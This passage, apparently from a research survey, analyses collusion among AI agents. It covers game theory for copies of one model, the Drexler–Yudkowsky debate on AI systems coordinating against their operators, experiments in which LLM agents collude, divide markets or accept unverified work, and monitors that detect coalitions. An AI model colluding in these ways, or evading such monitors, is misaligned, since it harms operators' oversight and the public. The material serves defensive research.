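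## Theory of agents that are copies of one model

Leniency, bounties and secret tests all exploit differences between coalition members. One member can gain by betraying another, or knows something the others would want to know. Copies of one model may have no such differences, and they may deviate together without agreeing to.

### Weights, goals, choices and errors

Copies share their weights by definition. They may also share goals, choices or errors, and each of these affects a different assumption of the theorems.

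Most of the theory still applies when agents share only their weights, because two copies with different prompts can have different information and earn different rewards. The main risk is to secrecy, because the protocols that replace a mediator need at least one agent's random number to be unpredictable. If a model tends towards certain numbers when it makes one up, any copy can find out which ones by making up numbers itself. The operator should therefore supply the random numbers from outside the model.

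Goals matter because the theorems start from each agent's own payoffs. Two copies that each want points for themselves have goals of the same form but conflicting interests, like the drivers in Chicken. If both instead want a certain feature in the product, they have the same interest, and the operator can no longer turn one against the other. The pirates' conspiracy broke up because a betrayer kept the coins, but pirates who share all their coins gain nothing by betrayal. Leniency fails for the same reason. In the earlier example, two silent agents expect 8 points between them, but if one reports, it gets 0 and its partner loses 50, so an agent that cares about the total stays silent.

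Copies whose choices always move together violate the assumption that some agents can deviate while the rest carry on, so knowing that no agent gains by deviating alone doesn't help the operator predict what they will do. This can happen even when the copies' interests conflict. For example, two copies playing Chicken with the same prompt and no randomness will both dare or both yield.

Copies may also all miss the same kind of bug. They gain nothing from this, so it isn't collusion, and fines won't deter it. Abraham and colleagues would count such agents towards t, the number that may do anything, instead of k, the number that may collude. Voting and error correction can fail when agents share a weakness, because both methods need enough agents to get each answer right.

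### How large a coalition to plan for

An operator should set k to the number of agents that might act together, whether or not they have agreed to. A cautious operator assumes that a whole model family acts together. If there are m families of s agents each and one family acts together, then n = ms and k = s. The condition n > 3k becomes m > 3, so the operator needs at least four families.

| Twelve agents divided into | k if one family colludes | 3k | Is n > 3k? |
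|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve families of one | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Six families of two | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Four families of three | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| Three families of four | 4 | 12 | No |
| One family of twelve | 12 | 36 | No |

Family size cancels out, so adding copies doesn't help. A thousand copies of each of three models fail the condition just as three single agents do. If two families might collude with each other, k = 2s and the operator needs seven families. The operator also needs seven if one family colludes while another makes a shared error, because then k = t = s and the threshold is 3k + 3t. If messages can arrive late, the threshold is 4k, so the operator needs five families even when only one colludes.

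When families differ in size, the largest must contain fewer than a third of the agents. Twelve agents in families of six, two, two and two fail this test, because the largest family contains half of them. The operator can fix this by letting only one agent from each family take part in the protocol. That leaves four agents and k = 1, which passes because 4 is greater than 3. Ten instances of one model can still do the work of ten agents, but the operator should count them as one when handing out shares or votes.

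This arithmetic assumes that different families act independently, which needs checking, since models from different developers can make similar mistakes.

If every agent is a copy and all share an aim, k equals n. No group can satisfy n > 3n, and even the most lenient threshold, n > k + t, fails. A mediator chosen from among the copies doesn't help, because it shares their aim and joins the coalition. As with the code reviewers, recommendations from an honest mediator outside the family don't help either if all the agents prefer another outcome. The operator then has to change the agents' payoffs or stop the deviation from succeeding.

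### Deviations that come all at once

Copies need not share an aim for their deviations to coincide. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of deviating on a given task. On average one agent deviates, whether or not their choices are related. The protocols for ten agents withstand coalitions of up to three, so the operator wants to know how often four or more deviate. If the agents choose independently, the probability is

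Σ C(10, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(10−j), summed from j = 4 to 10,

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to pick j agents out of ten. This comes to 1.3%. If the agents always choose alike, it is 10%.

| Number that deviate | Independent choices | Identical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 90% |
| One to three | 64% | 0% |
| Four or more | 1.3% | 10% |

Partial similarity gives a rate in between. If the agents choose alike on half of the tasks and independently on the rest, four or more deviate 5.6% of the time.

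When agents deviate independently, adding more of them makes the protocols much less likely to fail. With forty agents, the protocols withstand coalitions of up to thirteen. If each agent deviates 10% of the time, the chance that fourteen or more deviate at once is less than 1 in 50,000 when they choose independently, but still 10% when they all choose alike. An operator that tests agents one at a time will measure a 10% rate in both cases. To tell the cases apart, it has to give several agents the same task and see whether they deviate on the same occasions.

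### The Prisoner's Dilemma between twins

Copies of one model can deviate together by accident because they share a tendency. They might also do so on purpose, without exchanging messages, if each reasons that the others will choose as it does. Philosophers have argued about this reasoning for decades.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes two prisoners who can each take or leave a thousand dollars. Each receives a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which leaving the money is cooperation. In Newcomb's Problem, a single player faces the same choice, but receives the million if and only if someone predicted that the player would leave the thousand. Lewis points out that one way to predict a person's choice is to put a replica of that person in the same position and watch. Each prisoner is such a replica of the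 other, though perhaps a poor one, so the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb Problems side by side. Lewis credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with the case in which the prisoners are twins and the replica is nearly perfect.

Under evidential decision theory, a prisoner treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. A prisoner who leaves the thousand can expect that its twin has left it too, and so expects the million. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice count. Neither prisoner's choice affects the other's, so taking the thousand always leaves a prisoner a thousand dollars richer than leaving it would. Lewis accepts the causal answer however alike the prisoners are, and however certain they are of deciding alike. Leslie (1991) disagrees. He imagines an exact double in another part of the universe who throws a stone whenever he does. Leslie doesn't cause the double's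 throw, but he says he "quasi-causes" it, and that this is just as good for getting things done.

How alike the agents must be depends on the payoffs. In the dilemma used earlier, two cooperators get 0.6 each, two defectors get 0.2 each, and a lone defector gets 1 while its partner gets 0. Let q be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. An evidential reasoner expects 0.6q from cooperating and 0.2q + (1 − q) from defecting. It cooperates if

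0.6q > 1 − 0.8q,

or q > 5/7, which is about 0.71. With Lewis's sums of money, the threshold is only 0.5005, because the million dwarfs the thousand. Agents that can gain a great deal by deviating together therefore need only slightly better than chance agreement to find the evidential argument persuasive.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, gives a different argument for cooperation. He argues that if reasoning settles the question at all, it gives everyone the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states get the same answer when they divide 507 by 13. Rational players will therefore either all cooperate or all defect, and each prefers that all cooperate. He calls players superrational if they take into account that everyone in the group reasons this way. Demski notes in an encyclopedia entry on superrationality that Hofstadter illustrated the idea with examples but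 never published a full theory.

Hofstadter tried it on twenty friends in 1983, with payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and 5 dollars, five times those above. Each friend made one choice that applied against all nineteen others. Universal cooperation would have earned each of them $57 and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. Some of the cooperators gave reasons unrelated to superrationality, including one who said he didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector.

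People have good reason to doubt that others think as they do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents have less reason for doubt, since they may use the same module to decide. The paper also cites Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to express more sympathy for evidential decision theory. A model may not act on the views it expresses about decision theory, but an operator shouldn't assume that its agents will reason as Lewis does.

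### Why causal reasoners may stop reading too

In the committee of code reviewers, copies can collude even if they all reason causally. One of Hofstadter's friends, Scott Buresh, noticed that he was inclined to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed that he was typical, estimated that a third of the others would cooperate, and defected because he calculated that he would do better that way.

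In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this method leads to defection whatever the estimate, but in the committee the choice depends on the estimate. Suppose a reviewer thinks that each of the other two will skip the reading with probability p. If it reads, it gets 1 when both others skip and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3 − 2p². If it skips, it gets 2 when both others read and 4 otherwise, for an average of 4 − 2(1 − p)². Skipping is better when p exceeds 1/4.

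A reviewer that notices even a moderate inclination to skip has evidence that its copies share it, which makes skipping its best reply. This does not require the reviewer to believe that its choice influences the others or reveals anything further about them. Evidential reasoning makes the problem worse, because exact copies that expect to choose alike compare 3 points each if all read with 4 each if all skip.

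Some joint deviations are hard for copies, though. Hofstadter imagines a trillionaire who offers a billion dollars to one of twenty people, on condition that exactly one of them sends a telegram. If they all reason alike without randomizing, either twenty telegrams arrive or none does. If they can't talk, their best strategy is for each to send one with probability 1/20, which produces exactly one telegram 38% of the time. A coalition of copies has the same difficulty if its plan requires one agent to act and the others to hold back. Almost any difference between their prompts can solve it, however. If the operator has numbered its agents, for instance, they may all expect agent 1 to act.

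### Agents that are similar but not identical

Kundu and colleagues count two language-model agents as exact copies only if they share the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. By this standard, three instances of one model instructed to look for different kinds of bug are only similar. Kundu and colleagues therefore define an equilibrium for agents with any degree of similarity, to model how language models might actually decide.

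Similarity equilibrium is defined for symmetric games, in which every agent has the same options and payoffs. Suppose that all the agents follow a strategy s, and one considers switching to s′. It expects each other agent to make the same switch with probability b and to stay with s otherwise. The strategy s is a similarity equilibrium if no agent expects to gain from any such switch. When b = 0, this is Nash equilibrium. When b = 1, s must be a shared strategy that gives each agent the highest payoff.

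In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, consider a cooperating agent that starts to defect with a small probability x. It gains 0.4x from a partner that still cooperates, and loses 0.6bx because the partner may change in the same way. Cooperation is therefore stable only if b is at least 2/3. (The earlier threshold of 0.71 assumes that a partner that doesn't make the same choice does the opposite. In the similarity equilibrium, it keeps doing what it did before.)

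The committee can fail with much less similarity among its reviewers. If one reviewer stops reading and each of the others follows with probability b, the first earns an average of 4 − 2(1 − b)² points. This exceeds the 3 points for reading once b is greater than about 0.29, so even reviewers that are far from identical can gain by stopping.

The bound that Kundu and colleagues prove, however, weakens as the group grows. In any similarity equilibrium with n agents, each agent gets at most R × (1 − b^(n−1)) less than it would under the best shared strategy, where R is the range of its possible payoffs. With b = 0.95, the shortfall is at most 5% of R for two agents and at most 37% for ten. Large groups won't necessarily fall short, but similarity gives them a weaker guarantee of reaching the outcome they prefer.

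Kundu and colleagues treat that outcome as desirable and say that exact copies do what is best for the collective. Their measure of welfare adds up the agents' payoffs and leaves out everyone else's. The best shared strategy for reviewers is to skip the reading, and for sellers it is to keep prices high. Agents that cooperate in this sense may therefore be colluding against their operator or the public.

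### Programs that inspect each other

Copies may be able to rely on more than a guess about how the others think. Suppose two players each submit a computer program to play on their behalf, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 0.6. If only one does, its program defects and the other player gets at most 0.2. The pair of identical programs is an example of a program equilibrium, and it produces cooperation in a one-shot game without a mediator, a penalty or any negotiation.

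*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this idea through Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998), Tennenholtz (2004) and others, and explains why it seldom applies directly. Agents rarely see each other's full code. Even if they do, a neural network would have to take as input another network at least as large as itself, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. Full transparency also creates many equilibria, some of them worse for the players than those of the original game.

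The paper replaces the code with a single number, given to each agent, that measures how different the other agent's policy is from its own. Each policy has a threshold, and an agent cooperates if its number is at or below its policy's threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. Each agent that cooperates gives the other 3 points, and each agent that defects gives itself 1.

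If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and get 3 each. Suppose agent 1 lowers its threshold by 0.1 to defect more. The distance between the two policies is now 0.1, so agent 1 cooperates only if the random error is at most 0.8, and defects 20% of the time. Agent 2 still has a threshold of 1, so it cooperates if its error is at most 0.9, and defects 10% of the time. Agent 1 gains 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 from agent 2's. Agent 1 is worse off because lowering its threshold made the two policies less alike, which led agent 2 to defect too.

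The paper also proves that a suitable measure of difference can support any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimise that payoff. A single number can thus support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code. But in the paper's experiments with small neural networks, two randomly initialised policies that learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation when they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents.

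The number could come from a mediator meant to help the agents cooperate, or simply from evidence that both agents come from the same code base. This gives operators a reason to be careful with shared monitors, because a monitor that estimates k by measuring how alike the agents are would help them collude if it passed them the result.

### The dispute about advanced systems

AI safety researchers disagree about whether people could use several highly capable AI systems to check one another. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks they could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks sufficiently intelligent systems would work together against their operators.

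Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can choose conditions under which collusion fails. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* repeats the argument and lists the conditions. The systems should be numerous and differ in their histories and objectives. They should communicate only through narrow channels, make single decisions instead of interacting repeatedly, and lack knowledge of the wider strategic situation. Collusion should also require every system to take part.

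Drexler thinks good engineering favours most of these conditions anyway. Someone who wants reliable answers will have several different systems propose solutions and others look for faults. Limiting communication between components reduces unwanted dependencies, and fixed models that don't carry memories from task to task give more stable results. He compares the arrangement to a human organisation. Some AI systems draft competing plans, people choose between them with advice from other systems, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan and monitor its progress.

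A puzzle by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf shows how hard unanimity can be to achieve. Twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but a single press leaves those who refrained with nothing. If each of the others independently refrains with probability p, the expected payoff from refraining is $1,000 × p^19, which exceeds $100 only if p is above about 0.89. Pressing is therefore the better choice if each of the others has even a 12% chance of pressing. Hofstadter describes how a small doubt can grow as each player realises that the others must have it too. A plan that needs the approval of all twenty independent critics would be fragile in the same way.

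In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) expects AI systems to collude successfully once they can reason about each other's code, or about the code the others might have. In his example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips checks designs from another with the goal of making staples. The operator intended neither goal. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its design through, and the checker approves the design if it can verify that commitment. In another version, the design contains the code for a new AI that the checker can see will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. He adds that people can't join such agreements because they can't reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence. He therefore expects twenty such systems to cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

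The two AIs in this example want different things, which is a serious objection to relying on diversity alone, because agents with different aims can still divide a gain. They have nothing to bargain over only if their interests are strictly opposed, so that whatever one gains the other loses. A designer would find it hard to produce that opposition reliably in systems whose aims nobody can specify exactly.

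Besides diverse aims, Drexler's answer relies on narrow channels and limited knowledge. The designer in the example has to know that a checker exists, predict how it will reason and get a proof of its own commitment through to the checker, and these barriers are meant to prevent that. Drexler also rejects the assumption that each AI has lasting ambitions for the universe. He thinks highly capable systems can answer questions or perform limited tasks without such ambitions. If he is right, there may be no common gain to divide. If training produces ambitious systems anyway, the operator depends on the barriers holding against agents that are better than people at getting around them.

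Both arguments are informal. Yudkowsky describes a mechanism by which very capable systems could collude, but he says that human-level minds couldn't use it, and his argument doesn't show when AI systems would be able to. Drexler gives conditions that make collusion harder, but he doesn't calculate how much protection each provides. His argument is more useful for present systems because operators can choose how many models to use and which of them can communicate.

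This offers little reassurance to an operator whose agents are all copies of one model. Copies violate Drexler's condition of diversity, and adding more of them doesn't help if they act together. They may also be able to predict each other long before they are intelligent enough to analyse unfamiliar code, because each can use its own reaction to predict how the others will react.

Some of the remaining barriers can work on copies. Copies can't share new facts without a channel, and they can't easily coordinate their timing without a common clock. An auditor can also save a copy's state, run it repeatedly under slightly different conditions and compare the results. The copy has no record of earlier runs and can't reliably distinguish a test from the real run, so a deception that works only under certain conditions risks exposure.

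### Copies that refuse together

The correlation that makes copies dangerous also makes them dependable if their aims are good. In the earlier example, each of the ten agents has a 10% chance of deviating. At least one deviates 65% of the time if they choose independently, but only 10% of the time if they all choose alike.

Whether copies are safer therefore depends on how many agents it takes to cause harm. If each of the ten has the password to a customer database, one bad agent is enough to leak it, and copies are safer. If harm requires four agents to act together, as in the protocols for ten agents, independent models are safer, because enough of them are bad 1.3% of the time, compared with 10% for copies.

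Copies with good aims are also hard to recruit into a coalition. A monitor from the same family prefers that a coalition's deviation fail, so it may report the deviation without being rewarded. The operator can learn about all the copies by studying one model closely, whereas with four model families it would have to study four. An attacker also has only one model to study, and instructions that mislead one copy may mislead the rest.

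Refusal can also protect people from the operator. If an operator orders its agents to conceal a safety defect and one copy refuses, the operator can't get around the refusal by asking another copy, as it might by asking a more compliant model in a mixed group. But if the model mistakes a legitimate task for a harmful one, every copy may refuse it, leaving the operator with no agent to do it.

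## Experiments on collusion among language-model agents and on rules that limit it

The theorems assume that agents weigh gains against penalties and then choose what benefits them most. A language-model agent may overlook a gain, misjudge a penalty or fail to carry out its plan. Researchers therefore test these agents in simulated tasks where the best joint result is known, and change one feature at a time, such as a private channel, a fine or a mediator.

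### What a private channel changes

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language-model agents that are supposed to pursue a common goal. In one task, the agents play software engineers dividing up a list of jobs. Each job has a public priority and takes each agent a different amount of effort, depending on skills that only that agent knows. The agents talk for several rounds, and then each claims one job or none. The team gains points for completed jobs, especially high-priority ones, and loses points for effort and for two agents claiming the same job.

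Two agents can do well here at the others' expense by steering them towards the worst jobs. To measure this, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's regret, which is the number of extra points it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choice stayed the same. The coalition advantage is

average regret outside the coalition − average regret inside it.

If two colluders each miss their best option by 1 point and the other agents miss theirs by 4 on average, the coalition advantage is 3. A separate language model, GPT-5.4, also reads the agents' messages and rates the signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

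The main experiment covered 19 models. In each team, two randomly chosen agents got a private channel, with no suggestion that they use it to collude. The rating of their talk was on average 0.51 points higher than on the same tasks without the channel (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Their coalition advantage was 0.31 higher, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may not have affected what the agents did. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, close to what chance alone would produce.

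Even the rise in suspicious talk is hard to interpret. On one of the judge's three scales, a score of 2 means coordination that could be normal cooperation. In a message that Nakamura and colleagues give as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits it and proposes that the two avoid duplicates, which the operator would want. The channel also gave the pair more room to talk, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra conversation.

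One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did gain from the channel. In a follow-up with 50 sets of tasks instead of 10, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). This result is exploratory, because Nakamura and colleagues chose the model for the large gain it had already shown and did not retest the others.

Agents colluded much more readily when prompted to. When the two agents were told that they belonged to a secret coalition and had to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the talk rating rose by at least 1 point in 15.

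Some coalitions made plans but didn't act on them, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". It gives no overall rate, but the advantage of prompted coalitions rose in 15 of 19 models, so at most four models can have talked much more collusively without gaining anything on average. Single coalitions within a model may have failed more often. With Kimi-K2-Instruct, prompted colluders gained little even when they could choose their jobs first. They had better options and didn't take them, so the failure was in their coordination, not the task.

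A coalition's power also depends on who is in it. In a second task, agents run hospital departments, and another agent distributes supplies among the hospitals. On a scale where 0 is the best possible result for the whole system and 1 the worst, teams without saboteurs scored between 0.04 and 0.09. Coalitions told to do damage regardless of the harm to themselves raised the score to between 0.16 and 0.30 if they included the supply agent. Coalitions of departments alone did less harm and often failed to achieve their goals. The theorems describe a coalition only by its size k, which suits agents with similar powers, but if one agent holds a key position, even a small coalition that includes it is a concern for the operator.

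Nakamura and colleagues also tested a rule against private deals. A monitor read the private channel and posted any talk of a coalition where the whole team could see it. In 40 pairs of runs with prompted colluders, all GPT-5.4-mini, the coalition advantage fell from 3.80 without the monitor to 0.42 with it. The monitor imposed no fine, so exposure alone was enough to reduce the advantage in this experiment, although the colluders had not been told to hide what they wrote.

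### Written and enforced rules in a market

An operator can add a prohibition on collusion to an agent's prompt with almost no effort. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares such a prohibition with a system of fines in a market where two agents run competing firms.

The market follows the Cournot model, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total production rises. There are two products, and each firm can make one of them more cheaply than its rival. The experiment replicates one by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which the price of a product was 100 − Q/2 for a total quantity Q, and each unit cost a firm 40 or 50 to make.

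With those numbers, firms that compete each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product, it sells 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800. A firm that breaks this arrangement by also making 20 units of its rival's product earns 200 more in that round, but if the rival responds by competing again, both go back to earning 1,444. The two can therefore keep the market divided without communicating. The agents in the experiment could not message each other. They saw past prices, quantities and profits, and kept private notes from round to round.

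Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this market under three conditions. In the first, agents only had to maximise profit. In the second, their prompt also prohibited coordinating production, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might monitor their decisions. Agents that disobeyed faced no penalty.

In the third, a public document set out what would count as evidence of collusion and the consequences. A program that used no language model checked each round for firms changing production in step, production levels that stayed unusually similar, products dominated by one firm, and firms that specialised in one product. A firm that triggered the program first got a warning. If the pattern continued, it paid a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Persistent coordination could lead to suspension from the market. Two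 rounds of improvement earned a credit that reduced the fines. Every round, each agent read its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

In the example above, the lowest fine leaves a firm with 1,170 of its 1,800, which is less than it would earn by competing, so the fines were large enough to deter collusion that the program caught reliably.

The study used three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in six pairings, with 90 runs per condition. It scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded their competitive levels.

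| | No rules | Written prohibition | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean collusion score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The penalties lowered the mean score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules, and by 1.21 compared with the prohibition. Scores fell in all six pairings. The prohibition had no consistent effect. Grok-4 Fast's mean score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

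Across 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, but granted only 30 credits for improvement. All but 9 runs had at least one sanction.

How much buyers gained is less certain, because the fines depend on the same measures that produce the collusion score. Two firms that each cut production of both products by a third would raise prices without raising their score. The notices also told the agents to diversify, so an agent could lower its score by following that advice. No condition gave agents the notices without the fines, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Total profits fell by 16%, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the fines.

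Still, the comparison with the prohibition is useful because a written rule is often an operator's only safeguard, and it was not dependable for these three models.

### Undoing collusion that has already formed

The fines applied from the first round, but an operator more often discovers collusion after it has started. The operator may then want to withdraw the reward that caused it or replace one of the agents. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests both remedies in a game by Shi, Zhang and Yang.

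Two agents each check a short program for bugs and then judge each other's work. They may accept it only after reading the complete record of what the other did. The record is at least 2,000 characters long, but their messages can't exceed 200, so the rule requires them to reject. But the work is usually sound, so accepting usually earns more points. An agent gets 10 points if it judges its partner's work correctly, and another 10 if its partner judges its work correctly. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

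To compare remedies, Cahyono let each pair of agents play until both had accepted in two episodes, then saved the full transcript. Several new runs started from that transcript, each with one change, so any difference between them comes from the change or from chance, not from how the pair came to collude. The study used 15 saved transcripts for each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

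| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
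| Reward stops, both agents' memory erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Withdrawing the reward did little to reduce collusion. Even the drop to 56% for GPT-6-Luna could be chance, since collusion fell in only 8 of its 15 histories. But pairs that never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion. After that, the agents' memory of earlier episodes kept it going.

The penalty was also too small to deter a pair. Suppose both agents did their work correctly. If both accept, each earns 20 points and loses 10 to the penalty, which leaves 10. An agent that rejects while its partner accepts also ends up with 10, so it gains nothing by being the only one to follow the rule. If both reject, each gets 0. Accepting together would be worse for them than rejecting together only if the penalty were above 20. Payoffs can't be the whole explanation, however, because most pairs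 kept accepting after they learned that nobody would pay them.

Cahyono replaced one agent in the pair by erasing its memory. With the reward stopped, that agent's verdict was always to reject, so the pair no longer colluded. The other agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts when the model was GPT-6-Luna, 99% when it was DeepSeek and 56% when it was Gemini.

Collusion returned while the reward was in effect. Within five episodes, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one newcomer had accepted together twice in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents started afresh. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run under both conditions. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran a different model from its partner.

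The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete records, and planted a fault in one agent's code. The partners had stopped insisting on the record, but they accepted the faulty code in only 2 of 135 cases. This failure is milder than the one in the committee of reviewers, where the agents stop reading altogether.

Further tests were exploratory and used only GPT-6-Luna:

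- Telling the remaining agent that it had a new partner made no difference. It still accepted 73% of the time.
- In five histories, agents that could remember only their last five episodes gradually stopped colluding after the reward ended. Those that remembered everything continued.
- Asked by an auditor whether the complete record had arrived, colluding agents never lied to protect their partner, in 60 answers.
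- On a different task, searching databases, a notice that the reward had stopped nearly ended the collusion. Both agents accepted in 1 of 25 episodes, compared with 56% on the programming task.

The last of these results suggests that the persistence shown in the table may not carry over to other work. Cahyono also selected only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, and collusion may be less persistent in pairs that take longer to start.

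### Do agents use mediators and contracts?

In theory, a mediator that acts for the agents can make cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but one that only gives advice cannot. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the first kind with language-model agents, which they believe no one had done before. They used six models and four games (three with two players, one with three) in which each player does better by being selfish but all do better if everyone cooperates.

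Without any added mechanism, every model defected throughout. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms. Agents could play the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's record, delegate their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract under which they paid each other based on their actions. The mediator followed a public rule, and its action depended on which agents had delegated.

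Mediators and contracts worked best. Repetition worked much less well when agents kept changing partners. Because the same models always defected without a mechanism, the better outcomes with a mediator suggest that many agents delegated to it. Most of them justified their decisions at least partly by self-interest, which is how the mechanism should work in theory. Cooperation also became more common when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-earning strategies displaced the others.

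Simpler agents have been less likely to delegate. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), learning programs played games with random payoffs, and one of the available mediators punished players that did not delegate. This mediator did well with two players and two actions each, but its results worsened as the number of players or actions grew. With many actions, very few agents delegated to it. The language models in *CoopEval* had at most four actions, so they may not have faced this difficulty.

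Contracts can also help when agents write the terms themselves. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had agents trade while trying to reach a goal on a map. One agent may have to help first and be rewarded only later, which tempts the other to take the help and leave. Enforced contracts led to better joint outcomes than trading alone could achieve.

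*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) finds that language-model agents violate contracts when it benefits them, which is why enforcement matters. Telling them not to, or having them interact repeatedly, made violations less common but often eliminated much of what the agents had gained from the contract. Prohibition had more effect than it did in the Cournot markets, but it didn't solve the problem without significant drawbacks in either case.

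Leaving the agents to punish each other is risky too. When people contribute to a common fund in experiments, letting them punish each other raises contributions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) finds that the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of nine language models, in one case by about half of what each player had available. Some protocols that replace a mediator rely on the remaining agents to punish one that deviates, so an operator has reason to test whether its agents would do that sensibly.

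The tests of mediators and contracts measured success by the agents' own payoffs. Like Kundu and colleagues' measure of welfare, this leaves out the effects on everyone else. The tests therefore show that language-model agents can use a mediator, but not that an operator can use one to stop a coalition.

### Larger groups and larger coalitions

None of these experiments tested the same rule against coalitions of increasing size. With only two agents, as in the Cournot markets and Cahyono's game, any coalition includes both, so no honest agent is left to object, outvote the others or refuse to join.

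*CoopEval* includes one three-player game. Each player starts with 1 point and can contribute it to a fund that returns half a point to every player for each contribution, so each gets 1.5 if all contribute. A mediator could contribute for everyone if all three delegate to it, and for nobody otherwise. Two agents that withdrew together would then get at most 2 points between them, compared with 3 if all three delegate, so in theory no pair gains by withdrawing, even if the two share their winnings. But Tewolde and colleagues had each agent decide for itself, so their results don't show whether a pair of language models would try to get around the mediator or find a way to do it.

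Nakamura and colleagues come closest to varying the size of a coalition. In a meeting-scheduling task, a growing number of agents repeated the same false claim, for instance that a colleague was away all week. Belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, though schedule quality fell less. Giving every agent a reliable record of the colleague's availability reduced false beliefs from 8 cases in 40 to none. That is a combined figure, and it doesn't show whether the record would work as well against a larger coalition.

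Experiments can also vary the numbers by adding honest competitors. Cahyono, Keppo and colleagues (2026) found that collusion among language-model sellers declines as sellers are added, though not steadily. But adding sellers changes the total number (n) without fixing the number colluding (k), since any number of them may be colluding.

The stakes in these experiments are points or simulated money that exist only in the prompt, and an agent may treat them differently from an aim it acquired in training. When the prompt orders agents to collude, as it does in most of the tests with more than two agents, the results show what a coalition can do once it exists but not how often one would form.

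The n > 3k bound remains untested because none of these experiments asked language models to replace a mediator with a protocol. Even the smallest test with a coalition of more than one agent (k = 2) would need seven agents that can carry out secret sharing without mistakes, plus a separate evaluator to compare the result with what the mediator would have done.

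## Experiments on detecting a coalition with a shared monitor

A penalty deters collusion only if the monitor catches the coalition often enough. Several research groups have measured how often monitors catch coalitions, and their results depend heavily on how they ran the test.

### What a monitor can read

A monitor can read the agents' public messages and their actions, such as votes, prices and code approvals. If it has access to the running model, it can also read activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Developers have that access to their own models, and so does anyone who runs a model with published weights, but an operator that rents a closed model usually doesn't.

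Researchers read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on examples from colluding and honest agents. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results into a score. A high score means that an agent's activations resemble those of the colluders in the training examples. However, the probe may have learned a difference between the two sets of examples that has nothing to do with collusion.

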